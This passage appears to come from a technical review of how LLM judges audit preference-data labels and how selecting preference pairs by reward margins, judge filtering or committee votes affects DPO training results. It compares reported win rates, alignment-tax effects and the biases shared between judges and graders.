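$$p = \frac{0.78 - 0.15}{0.70} = 0.90.$$

The judge disputes 22 per cent of the labels, but only about 10 per cent are wrong.

The denominator also magnifies differences between subsets. At this accuracy, a 7-point gap in agreement corresponds to a 10-point gap in label accuracy. Sampling error grows by the same factor of 1.43, so the correction doesn't make a difference any more statistically significant.

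The estimated share of correct labels is sensitive to the judge's accuracy, $a$. With the same agreement rate of 0.78, an accuracy of 0.80 implies that 97 per cent of the labels are correct, while an accuracy of 0.90 implies 85 per cent. Few researchers know their judge's accuracy on their own data that precisely, and a benchmark score is a poor substitute. Suppose two subsets each have 90 per cent correct labels, but the judge is 85 per cent accurate on one and 70 per cent accurate on the other. It will agree with 78 and 66 per cent of the labels. Correcting both rates with $a = 0.85$ would give estimates of 90 and 73 per cent, so the subset that is harder to judge would wrongly appear to have worse labels.

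Under the formula, agreement can't exceed the judge's assumed accuracy. If the measured agreement is higher, the formula gives an impossible $p$ above 1, which means that the judge is more accurate on these pairs than assumed or that its errors coincide with the labels' errors.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a judge errs more in one direction than the other. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect and matched human raters on 88.3 per cent of them. In 10.8 per cent of all cases it rejected an answer that the raters accepted, and in 0.9 per cent it accepted one that they rejected. It therefore passed 62.1 per cent of the answers, while the raters passed 72.0 per cent. Applying the formula with $a = 0.883$ raises the judge's figure to 65.8 per cent, which closes little more than a third of the gap.

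The remedy is to use two accuracies, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does by working with separate true-positive and false-positive rates. For preference labels, let $a_1$ be the judge's accuracy on correctly labelled pairs and $a_0$ its accuracy on mislabelled ones. Then

$$A = a_1 p + (1-a_0)(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{A - (1-a_0)}{a_1 + a_0 - 1}.$$

In the legal example, the corresponding rates are 0.85 for answers that people accepted and 0.968 for answers they rejected. The formula necessarily gives 72 per cent because the rates come from the same data.

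### Mistakes that the judge and the reward model share

The correction fails when the judge tends to be wrong on the same pairs as the reward model that made the labels. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models, like judge models, favour longer responses. A reward model may therefore label the worse response as chosen because it is longer, and a judge with the same bias will confirm the label.

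Suppose a judge endorses 85 per cent of the correct labels in each of two invented subsets. In subset A, 80 per cent of the labels are correct, and every wrong label marks a longer, worse response as chosen. The judge endorses 80 per cent of these wrong labels. In subset B, 90 per cent of the labels are correct and the errors are unrelated to length, so the judge endorses only 15 per cent of the wrong labels.

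| | Subset A | Subset B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80% | 90% |
| Judge's agreement | 84% | 78% |
| Estimate with $a = 0.85$ | 99% | 90% |

The worse subset leads by 6 points in the audit and by almost 9 after the correction. The formula with two accuracies would give the right answer for A, but its denominator is only 0.85 + 0.20 − 1 = 0.05, so it multiplies any sampling error by 20. The denominator is this small because the judge endorses right and wrong labels at nearly the same rate. Its verdicts therefore carry little information about which labels are right, whatever formula is used.

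*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how often three language-model judges repeated the errors of a different kind of system, a decision model called Jev. On 92 health-related items that Jev got wrong, the three judges gave the same wrong answer in 55.8 per cent of their verdicts. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected share would have been 27.5 per cent. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for the reward models and judges used to select preference pairs, but independent errors are unlikely because reward models usually start out as language models.

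### What each remedy removes

Showing the judge each pair in both orders cancels out verdicts based only on position, but counting conflicting verdicts as ties also discards any real preference the judge had. This rule would turn more than half the pairs into ties for the models Awuni and colleagues tested. Soumik found that swapping the order alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. Combining swapping with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning added 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, but had no clear effect on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Swapping does not correct biases related to length or formatting, or errors caused by missing knowledge.

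Using several judges from different model families can dilute the preferences of any one family. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's make-up changed 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel with equal representation. If three judges were each right 85 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 94 per cent of the time, but in practice the gain is much smaller. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median verdict of three language models never beat the best single judge. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out.

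It helps more to find a judge without the bias in question. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found length bias in all except the one from the Skywork family. For an audit, the judge should above all differ from the reward model that made the labels.

A high overall rate of agreement between judges can also hide disagreement on some kinds of pair. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, relabelling by other judges reversed only 1.2 per cent of the 1,220 pairs, but 957 of those pairs depend on whether a response answered the question or declined to, which the judges almost never dispute. The other 263 depend on whether an answer was faithful to its sources, correct or complete. Only about 62 per cent of these kept their original preference, and they account for nearly all of the 101 pairs that lost it. Agreement also doesn't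 show that the judges are accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that clustered errors can raise a reliability statistic, and that measuring a judge's accuracy requires trusted labels.

A small sample labelled by people can be used to estimate the judge's errors. It has to include pairs where the judge agrees with the original label, because both can be wrong. Prediction-powered inference, for example, takes the judge's result on a large sample and corrects it by the average difference between people and the judge on the small one. Suppose the judge agrees with 84 per cent of 2,000 labels, and on another 200 pairs the judge agrees with 85 per cent of the labels while people agree with 80 per cent. The estimated share of labels that people would agree with is then 84 − 5 = 79 per cent. This method doesn't assume that the judge's errors are independent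 of the errors in the labels.

Adding the judge's verdicts improves such an estimate only if the judge rarely disagrees with people. The 200 human verdicts alone would give a margin of about ±5.5 points. Adding the judge's verdicts narrows this to ±4.6 if the judge and the human raters disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, but widens it to ±6.4 if they disagree on 20 per cent.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects which items people label to check a judge, instead of using the usual random sample. Several other models first score all the items that the judge has scored. Metric Match then draws 20 random subsets, each with as many items as people can label. It computes how closely the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores in each subset, and keeps the subset whose correlation is nearest to that of the whole dataset. People label only that subset. The assumption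 is that if the judge's agreement with the other models is typical in a subset, its agreement with people will be typical there too.

Across 75 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion, this method reduced the average error in the estimated reliability by 18.7 per cent and matched random selection with 32.5 per cent fewer labels. It beat random selection in only 53.8 per cent of individual trials, so someone who runs one audit shouldn't expect much from it. Unell and colleagues designed it for correlations between scores on a rating scale, and it hasn't been tested for estimating agreement on preference pairs.

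Checkable tasks avoid most of these problems. No judge is needed when a program can run the code or compare the final number, and judging is much easier with the right answer in the prompt. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tests models on a graduate economics exam, gave its main judge the verified answers. A second judge agreed with its verdicts on 97.6 per cent of 2,634 responses. But according to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges tend to follow their own knowledge when a reference answer contradicts it. In the *Zulu Dawn* pair, for example, a judge that knows the word "impi" might accept "Impis" instead of the correct "No answer".

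Most preference data is advice, explanation and conversation, where there are no known answers to check the judge against. For a general dataset, the most useful combination is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and to have people label a sample. Swapping the order is an easy way to deal with position bias, and only people can expose errors that the judge and the reward model share. A metric that does well in the judge's audit can then be tested on prompts with known answers.

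### When people themselves differ

All of these corrections assume that one response in each pair is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources, including Anthropic-HH, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. On 11,524 pairs, or 23 per cent, at least a third of the judges that gave a clear verdict disagreed with the majority.

More capable judges did not resolve the disagreement with the original labels. The best of the 21, Kimi K3, matched 72.7 per cent of them. Qwen3.5-27B matched 70.8 per cent, slightly more than the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family (69.1 per cent). Some of the disagreement must come from wrong labels, but people also disagreed with one another. Cao and colleagues showed seven people 21 cases on which the models differed, and pairs of people chose the same response only 57.6 per cent of the time,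 compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

The researchers also asked the judges which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail or warmth. Judges that chose different winners still agreed on the attributes 85.9 per cent of the time. For example, 19 judges split eight to eleven over two home workout plans, but all rated one plan more specific and nearly all rated the other more insightful. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges detect much the same qualities but weigh them differently.

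The 85.9 per cent figure overstates this consensus because it covers only comparisons in which both judges gave a definite answer and kept it when the order of the responses was swapped. Cases in which the judges chose different winners made up about a fifth of the total. Agreement was also much lower on factual accuracy (64.2 per cent) and on whether the final answer was correct (66.0 per cent). A more capable judge or a reference can settle these disputes because they have a right answer.

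A stronger judge can't settle how to weigh warmth against brevity. Longer responses tend to be preferred in some of the 17 sources and rejected in others, so a judge with fixed preferences will find more "errors" in some sources than in others. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual attributes and refitted only the weights to each source's labels, average agreement on unseen pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved.

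Auditors have to specify whose preferences the labels should reflect and state that standard in the judge's prompt. A panel of people can then identify the pairs on which they disagree under the same standard. The auditors should count these pairs separately, because preferring either response isn't wrong.

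## Training on the selected pairs

An audit estimates how many labels in a subset are right, but only training on the subset shows whether it improves a model. Several teams have each trained copies of one model on different subsets, and their results conflict even on whether to select pairs with large or small margins.

### Positive, near-zero and negative margins

Deng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs at a time, which is 2 to 3 per cent of each dataset. They removed a few outliers with extreme margins, then took pairs from the top and the bottom of each ranking. For the near-zero sets, they sampled pairs with margins between −1 and 1. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

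| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
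| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins did serious damage on all three datasets. Pairs with the most positive margins beat random pairs on two datasets but did 16 points worse on the Reddit summaries. Pairs with near-zero margins did three to six points worse than random pairs. With only 400 test prompts for each of the first two datasets, the difference is clearly larger than the sampling error only on UltraFeedback.

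BeeS, which combines the two margins, was the only rule that beat random pairs everywhere. On the Reddit summaries it did far better than either margin alone. This makes sense if the pairs with the largest values of each margin include many bad ones that the other margin can filter out. The explicit margin was little help on Anthropic-HH, where training on even the pairs with the most negative explicit margins produced a win rate of 70 per cent. Deng and colleagues suspect that the reward model had not learned the kind of preferences in that dataset.

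The training loss fell as quickly on pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive, but levelled off much higher on pairs with margins near zero. The model therefore learns strongly negative pairs easily, but training on them makes it worse. A rule based on absolute margins groups the two extremes together, although training on them has opposite effects.

A second trial used 8-billion-parameter models and 6,000 pairs, or 10 per cent of the data. It also included a rule that picks pairs whose two responses are about equally easy to predict from the prompt, on the theory that such pairs are instructive. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" is a Llama-3 model after supervised fine-tuning only, and "Instruct" is Meta's finished chat model.

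| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, Base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama variant, Base | Llama variant, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Similar responses | 13.9 | 28.2 | 11.1 | 35.0 |
| Largest explicit margin | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margin | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Full dataset | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

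BeeS scored highest in every column, but it beat the better of the two margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, which is within the sampling error. The implicit margin was better on the original UltraFeedback, while the explicit margin was better on the Llama variant. Combining them therefore seems useful mainly because it avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one.

Training on the pairs BeeS selected also beat training on the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points. On other models, the advantage ranged from only 0.2 points for Qwen-2.5-14B to 8.0 for Mistral-7B, with 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

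### Small gaps and hard pairs

Qi and colleagues report gains from the opposite end of the ranking, the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs, and GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. SHP, the first dataset in the table, has 385,000 pairs labelled by people, while the other three datasets have synthetic labels.

| Training pairs | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
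|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps | 17.9 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 19.9 |
| Random | 16.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.6 |
| Selective DPO | 16.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.1 |
| Full dataset | 17.8 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 18.7 |

Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on random pairs on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points, but each difference is within the sampling error. The four results aren't independent confirmations, because they share one starting model and one set of test prompts. The model scored 2.6 per cent before preference optimisation and between 16.6 and 19.6 per cent after training on random pairs, so almost all of the improvement in this experiment came without selecting the pairs by gap.

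Selective DPO is based on the opposite view of difficulty. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, where they warn that difficult examples can harm training. It drops hard pairs and, according to Qi and colleagues, favours pairs with a large margin and little uncertainty. In Qi and colleagues' trial, it did no better than random selection on any dataset. The small selection budget may have put it at a disadvantage. A rule that removes hard pairs leaves a broad range of easy and moderate ones if it can keep most of the data, but only the easiest if it can keep just a tenth.

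### What might reconcile the margin results

The size of the budget probably explains part of the conflict. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so their subsets start with strongly negative pairs like those that did so much harm in the 2,000-pair trial, but a budget of 10 per cent also includes many milder pairs. On SHP, a reward model trained on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest margins reached only 62.8 per cent accuracy on RewardBench. Training on the lowest 10 per cent raised this to 70.6, compared with 68.8 for a random 10 per cent.

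The poor result at 5 per cent is more likely due to the lowest-ranked pairs being harmful, as Deng and colleagues found, than to a shortage of data. That subset still has about 19,000 pairs, while the 10 per cent subset of UltraFeedback has only 6,100, and the reward model trained on it reached 73.3 per cent. A random 5 per cent of SHP would have settled the question, but the comparison doesn't include one.

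What a negative margin means also depends on the scoring model's training data. BeeS trains its small model on the dataset that the model will score, so a strongly negative margin means that a pair conflicts with the general pattern of that dataset's labels. The small-gap rule uses a model trained on other preference data. Its negative margins can come from wrong labels, but also from differences between the preferences recorded in the two datasets or from the scoring model's own mistakes. In the last two cases, the pair may be worth training on.

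Results on Anthropic-HH give some support to this explanation. A reward model trained on the tenth of that dataset with the smallest gaps scored 70.5 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 68.0 for a random tenth and 71.1 for the full dataset. The small-gap subset would probably not have beaten a random one if most of its labels had been reversed. Yet training on the pairs with the most negative margins, as computed by the other team's small model, cut the win rate on the same dataset from 84 to 32 per cent.

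Label noise can also explain why findings differ on pairs with margins near zero. Yang and colleagues found these pairs more useful than random ones, but no label in their data was wrong by their main grader's standard. In an existing dataset, labelling errors among these pairs can cancel out the benefit of learning from uncertain cases.

None of the published trials covered here changes only the scoring model, the budget or the sign rule, so how much each explanation contributes remains unknown. However, the trials all support a second check on pairs with strongly negative margins. A rule that selects for small margins should therefore either exclude pairs with negative margins or have a judge or reward model confirm their labels first.

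### Majority votes, single judges and flipped labels

A judge can do the filtering itself. Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers. The table shows the average scores for the main methods, where higher is better.

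| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
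| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

The majority vote removes a pair when at least four of the six reward models rate the rejected response higher. It was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Its lead was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the second-best method, selecting for prompt variety, scored 7.17.

Five of the methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. Removal gave the higher score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. In the first training stage, the model learns to imitate the chosen responses, so flipping a label also makes it imitate a response that the original annotators rejected. Flipping might do less harm if only the DPO stage used the flipped labels.

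Yeh and Li examined pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and so keeps the pair about half the time, whereas a committee splits its votes and is more likely to remove the pair. But if each of six reward models votes at random, at least four will vote against the label only 34 per cent of the time (22/64), so the committee would remove fewer such pairs than a single judge that guesses. Tied scores are a more likely explanation. GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 10, and a pair stays in the dataset when the ratings are equal, as they often will be for two equally bad responses. Reward models almost never give equal scores.

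One result casts doubt on how stable these scores are. The unanimous rule removes the pairs that all six reward models reject, which are a subset of the pairs the majority rule removes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the smaller set cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the larger set raised it to 8.48. It seems unlikely that removing only the most clearly mislabelled pairs would nearly halve the score. Variation between training runs could explain the drop, and if it does, smaller differences in the table mean little on their own.

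In further runs, however, removal by majority vote usually raised the score. Yeh and Li repeated the comparison with eight preference optimisation algorithms on the four datasets, and the score rose in 30 of the 32 combinations. With DPO and five base models, it rose in 15 of 20. The five failures were all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, and none were on Anthropic-HH or PKU-SafeRLHF. The benefit of cleaning thus seems to depend more on the dataset than on the algorithm.

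The benchmark's other measure, the win-tie rate, is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o rates the model trained on cleaned data as better than or equal to the model trained on the original data. A rate above 50 per cent doesn't show an improvement, because it includes ties. If two equally good models tie on 30 per cent of prompts, each wins 35 per cent and the win-tie rate is 65 per cent. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates between 58 and 69 per cent, although ten of them lowered the average reward. With 200 test prompts, each rate also has a margin of error of about seven points.

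For methods that remove a fixed share of pairs, Yeh and Li tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent and reported the best result. This gives those methods an advantage over the majority vote, which has no such setting to tune, so the majority vote's lead is, if anything, understated.

Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts ignores the responses and labels, yet it improved the model on three of the four datasets. On Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, it beat the GPT-4o filter with less than a tenth of the pairs. There is no random subset of 6,000 to compare it with, so some of the gain may come from shorter training. Still, the results show that a model can improve without a judge approving the labels.

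### One filter, two target models

Zhang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on different subsets of UltraFeedback. Random selection, the GPT-4 filter, the reward-model filter and LossDiff-IRM each kept 64 per cent of the pairs. Another judge, GLM-4-Plus, compared each trained model with itself before preference optimisation, so a score of 50 per cent means no improvement. Vicuna-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions.

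| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B, Vicuna-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B, Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 73.8 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Random | 75.9 | 68.1 | 64.1 | 58.9 |
| Best by GPT-4 score | 81.1 | 80.3 | 63.8 | 52.2 |
| Best by reward model | 83.8 | 76.9 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| $M_{AP}$ | 80.9 | 74.7 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1 | 86.9 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
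| Dropped by LossDiff-IRM | 61.2 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 46.9 |

Filtering by GPT-4 score improved Llama's results on both benchmarks. For Qwen, it made no difference on AlpacaEval and lowered the win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 62.1 to 52.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that a pair's value depends on the target model. The drop is weak evidence, because Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions and the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. It is safer to conclude that the filter helped Llama and had no measurable effect on Qwen.

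This filter also does not check the labels independently, because it uses the same GPT-4 scores that determined which UltraFeedback responses were labelled as chosen. It selects the pairs for which GPT-4's original preference was strongest, so the trial provides little evidence about using a stronger judge to reread the pairs.

LossDiff-IRM did best in all four columns. On Llama, it beat $M_{AP}$ by 6 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Vicuna-Bench, but on Qwen the two scored about the same. Both metrics use information about the target model, and both clearly beat the GPT-4 filter on Qwen.

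However, LossDiff-IRM used more labelled data than the model trained on "all" pairs. Zhang and colleagues set aside 12,227 labelled pairs for validation and counted the remaining 48,908 as the full dataset. LossDiff's auxiliary model is trained on the validation pairs, which the "all" model did not use. A stricter baseline would be trained on both sets.

The dropped pairs produced the worst models, as expected if the metric works. But the Llama model trained on them still beat its starting point on more than 60 per cent of prompts. If most of their labels had been wrong, it would probably have won on fewer than 50 per cent. Many dropped pairs must therefore have had correct labels and some training value, though less than the pairs LossDiff-IRM kept. The dropped set is also little more than half the size of the kept set, so some of the gap may be due to the amount of data. Training on a random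 subset the size of the dropped set would show how much.

### How many pairs to keep

The best budget differs widely between trials. On SHP, the small-gap rule reached its highest RewardBench accuracy, 71.1 per cent, with 15 per cent of the pairs. But accuracy stayed between 69.8 and 71.1 per cent for all budgets from 10 per cent upwards, so the results don't identify a precise optimum.

Cleaning experiments test how much data to discard. Yeh and Li removed the pairs with the lowest margins according to reward models trained on the same dataset. The table gives the average reward after DPO.

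| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

They conclude that removing 20 to 30 per cent of the pairs works best, which would match the estimated share of wrong labels in Anthropic-HH. The rewards support this only loosely. On Anthropic-HH, the best result is at 30 per cent and the worst is at 20, and on UltraFeedback every further cut made the model worse. The scores vary so much that locating an optimum would take several runs at each percentage.

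Comparing a selected subset with the full dataset changes both the choice of pairs and the amount of training. Deng and colleagues trained for two passes over whichever pairs they used, so a model trained on a tenth of the data also received about a tenth of the updates. On the Reddit summaries, 2,000 random pairs gave a win rate of 46.5 per cent, while all 92,858 pairs gave only 36.8 per cent. A random subset is no cleaner than the whole, so the full run must have done worse for some reason other than a higher share of bad labels. Overtraining is an obvious candidate. Stopping the full run after the same number of updates as the subset run would show how much of the "less is more" effect comes from selection.

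The necessary number of pairs also depends on $\beta$, which controls how quickly a pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as the model learns from it. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 20 more than the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margin is 2 and the pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the margin is 0.2 and the weight is 0.45, so the model keeps learning from the pair for longer. With $\beta = 0.01$, 3,000 pairs chosen by BeeS trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct about as well as the full Llama variant of UltraFeedback, which is 20 times larger.

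The low setting is risky with extreme margins. Deng and colleagues used it for two passes over the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest margins. The Llama and Mistral models still answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell by more than 10 points. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses had dropped sharply. Pairs with very large margins can therefore harm training even when their labels are right, which is one reason to cap margins or remove outliers before selecting.

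Selection can also save training time when the target model generates new pairs in rounds. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each and used BeeS to keep 5,000 pairs per round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct finished with a length-controlled win rate of 48.5 per cent, against 44.5 per cent when trained on all the pairs. The base model finished with 32.3 per cent, against 29.0 per cent. After the first round, the base model trained on selected pairs was slightly behind, so a one-round trial of that model would have favoured training on all the pairs. The target model still has to write responses to all 20,000 prompts in each round, and the reward model still has to score them.

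A small budget can sharply reduce accuracy in one category while changing the average score only modestly. In the reward-model tests on Skywork, the small-gap tenth reached a total of 75.9 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 78.1 for the full dataset. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5 to 61.4 per cent, while accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 68.9 to 77.9. A random tenth did about as badly on reasoning (63.4), as did the other selection methods, so the drop was caused by the small budget and not the small-gap rule.

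### Graders that resemble the selectors

A trial is circular when the model that selects the pairs and the model that grades the result have the same biases. Suppose both overrate answers with bullet points. Selection then favours pairs whose chosen response has bullet points, and the trained model uses them in 70 per cent of its answers instead of 50. If a bulleted answer is 10 percentage points more likely to win with this grader, the win rate rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points without any improvement in quality, and many of the gains in these trials are no larger than that.

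Yeh and Li offer a partial test of whether a judge favours data it has filtered, since they use GPT-4o both as a filter and as the judge for the win-tie rate. Training on the data GPT-4o cleaned gave a win-tie rate of only 49 per cent on Anthropic-HH and 47 per cent on HelpSteer2, compared with 71 and 75 per cent for the data cleaned by the reward models' majority vote. Using the same model as filter and judge therefore does not guarantee a high win-tie rate, at least where the filter did little to improve the data.

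The majority vote faces a similar objection, because reward models selected the pairs and another reward model produced the average scores. Two more reward models therefore graded the same outputs. Across the three graders and four datasets, the majority vote scored higher than no cleaning in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was on UltraFeedback, where one of the added graders scored it slightly lower, at 0.560 against 0.563. GPT-4o's win-tie rates also favour the majority vote, and people largely agreed with GPT-4o in a check on 50 pairs of outputs from Anthropic-HH. The gains on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF are therefore unlikely to come only from similarities between the selecting and grading models, but the small gain on UltraFeedback might.

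Length is the easiest shared preference to check. In the 6,000-pair trial, BeeS beat the full dataset by 3.6–4.0 points on the raw win rate. In three of the four settings, length control cut the lead to 1.4–2.2 points, so longer answers accounted for about half of it. Qi and colleagues checked the small-gap rule by training a reward model on the longest tenth of Skywork's pairs. On RewardBench, it scored 1.1 points higher than a model trained on a random tenth, while the model trained on the small-gap tenth scored 4.0 points higher. When they divided each response's implicit reward by its length before computing the gap, the small-gap gain fell to 2.3 points, so length accounts for a noticeable part of the rule's success but not all of it.

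### Abilities lost during training

Win rates on open-ended prompts don't show whether a model has become worse at mathematics or programming. Researchers call such losses the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, took these losses into account when selecting pairs. They measured the average change on five tests of general knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, code and mathematics. They measured alignment as the share of held-out Anthropic-HH pairs for which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability, rather than with a judge.

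Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score with three parts and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals:

$$s = \tilde s_{\text{margin}} + \tilde s_{\text{length}} + \lambda\, \tilde s_{\text{similarity}}.$$

The tildes mean each part is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 1 for Llama and 2 for Qwen. The margin part comes from the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token before training. A large difference in either direction raises the risk, because the model has little left to learn if it already favours the chosen response and would have to change a great deal if it favours the rejected one. For Llama, a difference in favour of the chosen response counts three times as much, so a difference of +0.4 has a risk of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 before rescaling, and one of −0.4 has a risk of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The length part grows with the difference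 in the responses' lengths. The similarity part measures how many distinctive words a pair shares with a sample of general-ability test material.

Kim and colleagues tested each part separately by sorting the data into fifths by that part and training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. The table compares the lowest-risk and highest-risk fifths, in percentage points.

| Risk score | Ability lost, lowest fifth | Ability lost, highest fifth | Alignment gained, lowest fifth | Alignment gained, highest fifth |
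|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Similarity | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

The margin result is the most striking, because Diwan and colleagues' filter keeps the pairs that did the most damage here. They tested it on multi-turn conversation, where a loss in mathematics or code could easily go unnoticed. The similarity result contradicts part of the reasoning behind the score. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs resembling general test material interfere with what the model already knows, but those pairs caused no extra loss of ability. The model only learned less from them about the preferences in Anthropic-HH.

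In the main trial, each method selected 5 per cent of the pairs. Training Llama on all the harmlessness pairs raised preference accuracy by 8.7 points but lowered general ability by 5.4 points. Training it on BALIGN's subset raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered general ability by 0.9 points.

Llama's score fell by 1.1 points after training on a random 5 per cent of the pairs, so almost all of the smaller drop with BALIGN came from training on less data. BALIGN's main advantage over random selection was in alignment, where random pairs gained 7.0 points. The corresponding drop for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.1 points with BALIGN, 0.7 with random pairs and 1.5 with the full dataset.

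Selecting for clear preferences made the loss of general ability worse. With the same small budget of harmlessness data, training on pairs chosen by BeeS lowered Llama's general ability by 3.0 points, nearly three times as much as training on random pairs. Selective DPO lowered it by 5.4 points, as much as training on the entire dataset. Both methods favour pairs with large margins. Each of these pairs may change the model more, which would explain both the methods' strong win rates elsewhere and the larger losses here.

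Preference accuracy avoids the biases of a judge but is affected by errors in the dataset. The test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so a model that learns the annotators' mistakes scores higher for repeating them. The measure also uses total log-probabilities, which favour short responses. Finally, a model can rank two existing responses correctly without writing better ones. BALIGN's figures are therefore good evidence about lost abilities but weaker evidence about the quality of the model's answers.
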